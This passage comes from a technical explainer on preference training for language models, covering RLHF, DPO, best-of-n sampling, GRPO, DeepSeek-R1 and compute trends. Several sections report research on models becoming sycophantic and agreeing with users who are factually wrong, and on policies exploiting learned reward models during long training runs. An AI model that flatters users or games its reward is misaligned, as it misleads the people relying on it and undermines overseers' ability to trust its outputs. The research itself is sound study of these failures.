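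Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is the raters' taste for the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters favor responses the pre-trained model already considers likely, even among equally correct ones. If the learned score therefore contains a term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the best policy for equally good responses becomes

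$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

If two equally good responses have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of the first rises to 0.69 when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and to 0.92 when $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$.

Other work attributes the sameness to the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the penalized objective greatly over-represents a majority preference. If 55% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, and the reference model uses both equally, the best policy uses the favorite 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and practically always at $\beta = 0.02$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward itself, and treats the penalty as only a partial defense. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also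 points to reward maximization, and notes that variety can still collapse with a penalty, depending on $\beta$. The optimizer can also contribute, through the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues found in translation systems.

The Olmo results show that human taste is not the only cause of sameness. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the pre-trained model's variety on school mathematics. That stage used no KL penalty, and its rewards were checked automatically, so no rater's preference for familiar text could have entered through them. RL-Zero's high average is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because its rewards did not cover tasks such as creative writing. It kept nearly all its variety in creative writing, but its stories were no better than the pre-trained model's.

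The biggest losses of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither comparisons nor a reward. Think's demonstrations came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix. Karouzos and colleagues therefore emphasize the composition of the data, though Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which makes the effect of the data harder to isolate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its training data, and that further fine-tuning brings the model's variety closer to that of the data.

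Developers have to address the loss of variety during training. Making Think answer without reasoning first did not restore it, and Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that more random sampling doesn't either. More varied demonstrations should help with the variety lost in fine-tuning. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a change to the preference-training objective that produced more varied text than the standard method.

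### Hedging and the limits of better instructions

Ouyang and colleagues attribute InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin to their own instruction to reward humility. If they are right, instructions to raters can directly shape a model's faults. They thought they could greatly reduce the hedging by having people search for prompts that provoke it and adding those prompts to the training data. Without such an instruction, people seem to prefer confidence, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that they approve flawed responses that sound assertive.

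*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view of sycophancy. It argues that a comparison reduces many considerations to one choice and that agreement with the user is an easily learned sign of quality, so no amount of preference data can remove the problem. The argument is persuasive when applied to collecting more of the same data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that checking their agreement with each other will not reveal.

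But the argument does not rule out better data. Community Alignment's raters tended to choose the less agreeable response on several kinds of doubtful claim, so comparisons don't always favor flattery. Instructing the reward model also helps. Claude 2's reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses when Sharma and colleagues put a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation.

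A language model that replaces human raters still needs careful instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favor flattery. The request did not mention agreement, but the rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each set of rules, and another with rules favoring the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite rules, and it was higher with the original rules in all 20 pairs. When the values were chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

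Telling raters to reward the truth doesn't help if they lack the knowledge or time to recognize it, and collecting more of their judgments only measures their mistakes more precisely. Detecting the problem from a model's internal activations is also difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting code from a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. The alternative is to help the rater, for example by having another model criticize the answer, write tests for a program or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies of such help had tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

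## Other ways to train on the same preferences

Replacing PPO cannot remove length bias or flattery, because both come from raters' choices. But PPO takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune, and developers can train on the same comparisons without a policy gradient. Some alternatives keep the reward model but drop reinforcement learning, and the most widely used one drops both.

### Choosing a response at answer time

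Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It generates $n$ responses to each request and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 responses scores on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Each of these steps quadruples the computation and raises the score by less than the step before. In the dialogue experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), quality stopped rising at about 128 responses.

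Best-of-n uses extra compute on every request, while PPO uses it only during training. Huang and colleagues' PPO run sampled 1 million summaries in total. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per request, so it passes that number after about 67,000 requests. PPO also uses compute to update the policy, so best-of-16 would take more requests to match its total compute, but a popular chatbot would still reach that point quickly.

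As in Malik and colleagues' tests, a better reward model helps best-of-n more reliably than it helps PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same comparisons. Using the smaller one to pick among a fine-tuned model's responses raised that model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points, and using the larger one raised it by 10.3. Policies trained with PPO against the same two reward models had nearly the same average scores, 62.2 and 62.8.

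### Fine-tuning on the best responses

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the extra sampling during training instead of at inference. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes the model on it with the ordinary next-token loss, as if a rater had written it. The best of 16 outranks 94% of the model's responses on average, so the model learns to produce in one attempt the kind of response that used to take many. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model.

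Meta trained the first four versions of its Llama 2 chat model this way and added PPO only after that. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models were trained on its selected responses. At first each round used only samples from the round before, but the third version became worse at writing rhyming lines, so the team added the best samples from all earlier rounds.

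The method uses less of the available information than RLOO does. If one of the 16 responses is terrible, the method only leaves it out of training, whereas RLOO would make it less probable. The samples also become outdated as the model trains, because they all come from the model at the start of the round.

### Estimating the value of every token

Q-learning, the method that Christiano and colleagues passed over in 2017, trains a network to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the total reward that will follow if the model adds token $a$ to the text $s$ and makes the best possible choices from then on. The model can then pick the token with the highest estimate. Since the reward model's score arrives only after the last token, each earlier estimate has to be built from the next one:

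$$Q(s_t, y_t) = R_t + \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token response involves 10 million of these estimates, and writing the response tests only 200 of them. Taking the maximum makes errors worse. Suppose that all 50,000 tokens are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.42 too high, and the formula copies this error into the estimate for the preceding token. A program that plays Atari games chooses among at most 18 actions, and the same calculation for 18 actions gives an error of 0.18. A policy gradient avoids the problem because it needs no estimates for tokens that the model didn't sample.

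*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) adds a more basic objection. If the objective rewards randomness as well as a high score, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. A language model's logits are then Q-values plus a constant at each position, so learning the Q-values is the same task as learning the policy.

They also have evidence that this task is hard. They trained two kinds of reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries. An ordinary one scored the finished summary, while the other had to compute its score from token log-probabilities, which in effect makes it a Q-function. The second kind predicted held-out choices less accurately and picked worse summaries in best-of-n sampling. The experiment fitted Q-values directly to comparisons, without the maximum in the formula above, so it gives little evidence of how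 well the full Q-learning procedure would do.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

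The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the constant that nobody can compute cancels:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The last step puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and inserts this difference into the reward model's loss:

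$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing this loss fits a reward model to the comparisons, but the reward model is now the language model itself. Its score for a response, $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called the implicit reward.

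For example, the reference model might give the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, with $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows the loss at the start of training and for two possible later policies.

| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | Implicit reward gap | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
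| A | −37 | −43 | 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| B | −45 | −51 | 0.1 × (−5 + 13) = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

At the start, the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, but the gap is zero because it measures only changes from the reference model. Policy A has changed as intended. Policy B has the same loss, although it makes the preferred response about 150 times less probable than at the start. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which no rater has judged.

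### Why open models adopted it

DPO needs no separate reward model, no value network and no sampling during training. With memory counted the same way as for PPO, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its frozen reference model take about 126 gigabytes, compared with 252 for PPO. The training loop is similar to supervised fine-tuning, so a team that can run supervised fine-tuning can usually run DPO.

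In the first experiments, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters.

DPO also suited teams that had no raters. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, the loss doesn't depend on where the responses came from, so a team can download comparisons of other models' responses and train on them. Such datasets were plentiful by 2024, when Ivison and colleagues compared 14 of them. By then companies were using DPO too, including Mistral AI, which used it for its open model Mixtral.

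### Controlled comparisons with PPO

Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same comparisons. The table shows average scores over benchmarks for factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
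| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (responses ranked by a language model) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (responses graded by a language model) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data moved the DPO scores by more than 6 points. PPO's largest gains were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3). It lost 2.5 points on truthfulness, mostly because of an 8-point drop on Nectar. PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain PPO's 1.3-point gain in reasoning. For a general chatbot, these differences would hardly justify the extra computation PPO requires.

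The gap was far larger on hard programming problems. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* tested a 34-billion-parameter model on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, a filter chose ten using the public tests, and those were run on the hidden tests. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none. Its training had collapsed and the model wrote meaningless snippets, so the zero is a poor estimate of how DPO usually does on code. But a variant trained on the model's own programs solved only 3.2%, so the source of the programs was not the only problem.

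### Over-optimization without a reward model

A DPO policy has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still get worse with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after only a quarter of the data.

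Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the result confirms that the curves rise and then fall, but not the exact formula. Smaller models over-optimized sooner. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate, so developers can't use these usual signals to decide when to stop training.

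Policy B illustrates the cause. Each comparison fixes only the gap between two responses, and the possible responses vastly outnumber the comparisons. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives an extreme case with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. In the only comparison, the first is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the second has probability zero, even if the policy writes the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. PPO could not produce that policy, because its penalty for writing the third response would be infinite. Real models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but in a small simulation with eight responses per prompt, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23.

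PPO catches such drift because it computes the penalty on responses the policy has just generated. DPO's $\beta$ applies only to responses in the dataset, so training does not correct the policy when it starts to generate something else.

Changing the loss reduces over-optimization somewhat. DPO's loss keeps falling as $g$, the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses $(g - 1)^2$, which penalizes a gap above 1 as much as one equally far below it. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

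*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with training a reward model and then using GRPO, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO kept getting better at predicting held-out choices during training, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. With GRPO, reward and win rate rose together throughout training. At equally small divergences from the reference model, however, DPO had the higher win rate. A short DPO run can therefore be worthwhile, provided that someone checks the responses the model generates and stops training before they get worse.

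### When the two routes should agree

These differences are puzzling because in theory both routes can lead to the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can express exactly the rewards $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for policies $\pi$ that the language model can represent. Fitting that reward model to the comparisons is the same problem as minimizing DPO's loss, and the policy that then maximizes the penalized reward is the $\pi$ in the fitted reward. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however well they cover the possible responses, but it assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the language model can represent it.

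An argument from information theory supports the same conclusion. The reward model's information about people comes entirely from the comparisons, so its scores for newly sampled responses can't add any.

The assumption that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive often fails. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effects of such a mismatch when data is unlimited.

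| | Policy network can represent the best policy | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network can represent the true reward | both methods find the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| It cannot | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | no general winner |

When data are limited, a reward model can be more accurate than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to use only a few features has an error of roughly $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, the errors are about 0.0009 and 0.1, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because rewriting the reward in terms of the policy hides the fact that few features matter. The task is artificial, but a preference that depends on a few qualities, such as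 accuracy and tone, plausibly has this structure.

### Fresh samples and the ease of judging

Swamy and colleagues tested for the gap while holding most other factors fixed. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from the same SFT model. Then they ran DPO on fresh data, a procedure called online DPO. For each post, they sampled 25 summaries from the current policy and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Both versions used the same loss, settings and number of updates, but online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

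Swamy and colleagues argue that this happens because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies. Consistent with this argument, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries in best-of-n sampling about as well as larger ones did. More data for the policy does not explain the result, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped.

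The argument predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tried two such tasks. With summaries of only two words, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by about one point at most. When the goal was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge could measure only if it knew that summary, online DPO gave no improvement. Both results fit the prediction, but neither is decisive, because two-word summaries leave any method little room to improve, and a reward model that has to guess at an unseen reference would be a poor guide whether or not the argument is right.

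Coverage is a second explanation, and the two could both be true. As a policy improves, it also writes better responses for the next round of comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that methods limited to the starting model's samples can need vastly more data. The safety experiments in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* show a large effect of this kind. DPO on a fixed dataset produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. Four rounds of sampling and relabeling with a reward model raised this to 99.9%, level with PPO, but the responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

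Online DPO loses part of DPO's appeal because it needs sampling and usually a reward model. He et al. avoid the reward model by scoring fresh responses with the policy's own implicit reward while continuing to train on the human comparisons. They report better results than DPO, PPO, RLOO and GRPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on fresh samples can make training unstable. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) emphasizes that online DPO, like policy gradient methods, also depends on what the model already writes.

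Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of learning a judge first to be larger on tasks that require long-range planning, where checking a result is much easier than producing it.

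## From learned rewards to checkable ones: how reasoning training took over the method

Work in mathematics and programming is far easier to check than to produce. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests, so training doesn't need a model of human judgment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps RLHF's training loop but replaces the reward model with such a check. The table compares InstructGPT with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with RLVR and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

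| Part of the training | InstructGPT, 2022 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SFT model | pre-trained model, no SFT |
| Reward | learned from rankings | correct answer, plus correct format |
| Source of the responses | the policy itself | the policy itself |
| Update | gradient of the log-probability, with clipping | gradient of the log-probability, with clipping |
| Baseline | value network | average reward of 16 responses to the same question |
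| Weight on the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Reference model | fixed | replaced every 400 steps |
| Responses sampled | 256,000 | about 5.3 million |

The update could stay the same because a policy gradient needs only a number for each response, from any source. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs, and because retraining the reward models would have taken more computation.

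### Group relative policy optimization

R1-Zero's algorithm, GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. Like RLOO, it samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

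$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. Every token of the right answer becomes more probable, including any mistaken step the model later corrected, and every token of the wrong answers becomes less probable.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages depend only on the share of right answers. For groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, they are:

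| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

The policy learns nothing from a question it always or never solves. For all other questions, dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a group add up to 16. Without the division, a question with eight right answers would count about four times as much as a question with one. The division helps the policy learn from rare successes on hard questions, but it also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If all 16 answers are correct but the checker rejects one, perhaps because of its notation, that answer gets the largest penalty in the table.

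Later variants treat this standard deviation differently, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses it to link the methods. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero because all the rewards are equal. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older RLHF methods, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

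### What happened to the value network, the clip and the penalty

DeepSeek dropped the value network partly to save memory and partly because a reasoning model may write a wrong step and later correct it, which makes the final result hard to predict from an unfinished response. The supplement to the version published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to GRPO at $\lambda = 1$, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues had also found best for RLHF.

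For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the researchers kept clipping but set the clip range to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. A good response could become 11 times as probable before its gradient disappeared, and a bad response's gradient never disappeared. They found that a low value cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one risked instability. They also used each response for only one update, which limited how outdated it could be. The program sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the last batch came from a policy 15 updates old.

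The KL penalty moved from the reward to the loss. For each response, GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

The first term averages 1 over responses sampled from the policy, so on average it cancels the last term and leaves the KL divergence. The extra terms keep each estimate from being negative. For example, a response that has become twice as probable gives $0.5 + 0.69 - 1 = 0.19$. According to the supplement, PPO's penalty can discourage long responses, which the researchers wanted to allow, because it adds up over the tokens. They also replaced the reference model regularly so that the policy could move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

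Practice still varies. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it.

### DeepSeek-R1 as the turning point

OpenAI already had a reasoning model, o1, but DeepSeek published a training recipe and released its models for anyone to download. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's only instructions in the prompt were to reason first, then answer, and put markers around each part. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for using the markers correctly.

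Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Human competitors average about 38%. Taking the most common of many sampled answers raised the model's accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest level of another set of math problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also grew much longer, although the reward included no term for length. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. They interpret this increase as the model learning to reflect. Some of it probably comes from longer responses, and "wait" surged after step 8,000, at roughly the time they doubled the length limit (step 8,200).

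R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. To make a usable assistant, the team trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages, and the table shows results after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a GPT-4 model to judge which of two responses is better.

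| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
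| R1, final | reinforcement learning with checks and learned rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The second stage also rewarded the model for writing a higher share of its words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores. The researchers accepted the lower scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

DeepSeek reintroduced learned rewards for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. If the batch size stayed the same, those 400 steps used about 205,000 responses, nearly as many as InstructGPT's whole run. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, made the helpfulness comparisons, judging each pair four times with the two responses in random order. The team kept only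 clear preferences and matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.

The table suggests that these 400 steps mattered. The second stage, which used only checkable rewards, added 15 points on AIME but only 6 on AlpacaEval, and ArenaHard fell by 4. The final stage added less than 2 points on AIME but 25 on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard. The ArenaHard gain should be discounted somewhat because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using a prompt in that benchmark's format.

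More training on the learned reward would have harmed the model. In one run of about 700 steps, its helpfulness score kept rising while its results on programming problems fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that the stages came in this order because preference rewards became feasible only after earlier training had made the model's reasoning solid.

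### The change in scale

Reinforcement learning used to take far less compute than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days for the final training of the largest InstructGPT, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.) The 60 included updates on pre-training text, so reinforcement learning alone took less. Lambert's lecture of December 2026 gives figures for three later models in hours of processor time.

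| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | part of 60 petaflop/s-days | under 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 0.14 million GPU-hours | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million GPU-hours | about 7.1 million GPU-hours | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million GPU-hours | about 0.44 million GPU-hours | about 4 times |

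DeepSeek's supplement supports the R1 figure but shows that it covers two models. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, and R1 took 41,000, which is only 1.5% of pre-training. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000, and the total excludes early experiments on a smaller model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, a ratio similar to that for total GPU-hours.

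Beam is the first open model from the American company Reflection AI. Its pre-training used 6,144 processors for less than four weeks, and its reinforcement learning then used 10,500 for four weeks, according to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's announcement. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports the same figures for reinforcement learning, along with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Multiplying processors by weeks for each stage gives Lambert's ratio. The Inkling figure is less certain because Lambert had to estimate how many processors its developer used for pre-training.

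Lambert points out that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because GPUs spend much of that time generating responses one token at a time. GPU-hours also leave out the computation used for checking. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model can run code) on CPUs, including those used for evaluations and experiments.

The same shift appears at the level of whole companies. An undated article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. In a later chart from the firm, which Lambert reproduces, pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the most recent quarters are estimates.

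### Whether RLHF made policy gradients central

The policy-gradient methods used to train reasoning models descend directly from RLHF, although RLHF may not be the reason they became standard. DeepSeek designed GRPO as a version of PPO that needs less computation. Early RLHF projects had adopted PPO from OpenAI, and GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and RLHF's reference model. A team with a working RLHF system already had most of the components of DeepSeek's training system, which has separate modules for sampling responses, running reward and reference models, performing automatic checks, and making updates by PPO, GRPO or DPO.

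Researchers also carried the method from one area to the next. John Schulman led the work on PPO and later worked on InstructGPT and reward model over-optimization. Lambert describes the past three years of projects as a bridge from replicating RLHF to the foundations of reasoning.

But the estimator does not depend on human preferences. When Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE on text in 2015, a program computed the rewards, so their setup was closer to RLVR than to RLHF. They lacked a strong pre-trained model, and RLHF did not supply that either.

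Checkable rewards also suit policy gradients because the method can use any score and learns from failures as well as successes. Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for using policy gradients in 2017, which was that the method copes well with a changing reward, but that hardly applies when the reward comes from a fixed answer key.

RLHF therefore probably explains why reasoning training used clipping and a reference model, and why several laboratories could scale it up so quickly. It explains less well why reasoning training used policy gradients at all. Someone with a capable pre-trained model and a set of mathematics problems could have started from the 1992 algorithm, and R1-Zero's success without demonstrations or human comparisons suggests that this would have worked. However, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on many web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so it may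 have gained some results of RLHF indirectly.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This is a new form of the earlier dispute over sharpening in machine translation. A common test is to give the model $k$ attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

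The result can reverse as $k$ grows, because training can greatly raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing the variety of the model's answers. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 47.5%. With 200 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

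*DeepSeekMath* gave early evidence for sharpening. Reinforcement learning made the right answer win a majority vote more often, but it did not increase the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts was right. The run was short by later standards and used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations. The R1 researchers write that novel reasoning abilities emerged, but also that reinforcement learning unlocked potential the pre-trained model already had, since its training text contained a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning.

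The distinction between teaching a model new abilities and making existing ones more reliable is less sharp than it sounds. If a problem needs 20 steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for anyone using it the solution is new. Training on easier problems can also get a policy gradient past its main limitation, which is that it needs some reward to learn from. The hard problem gives almost no reward at first, but the model can earn reward on easier problems that share its steps.

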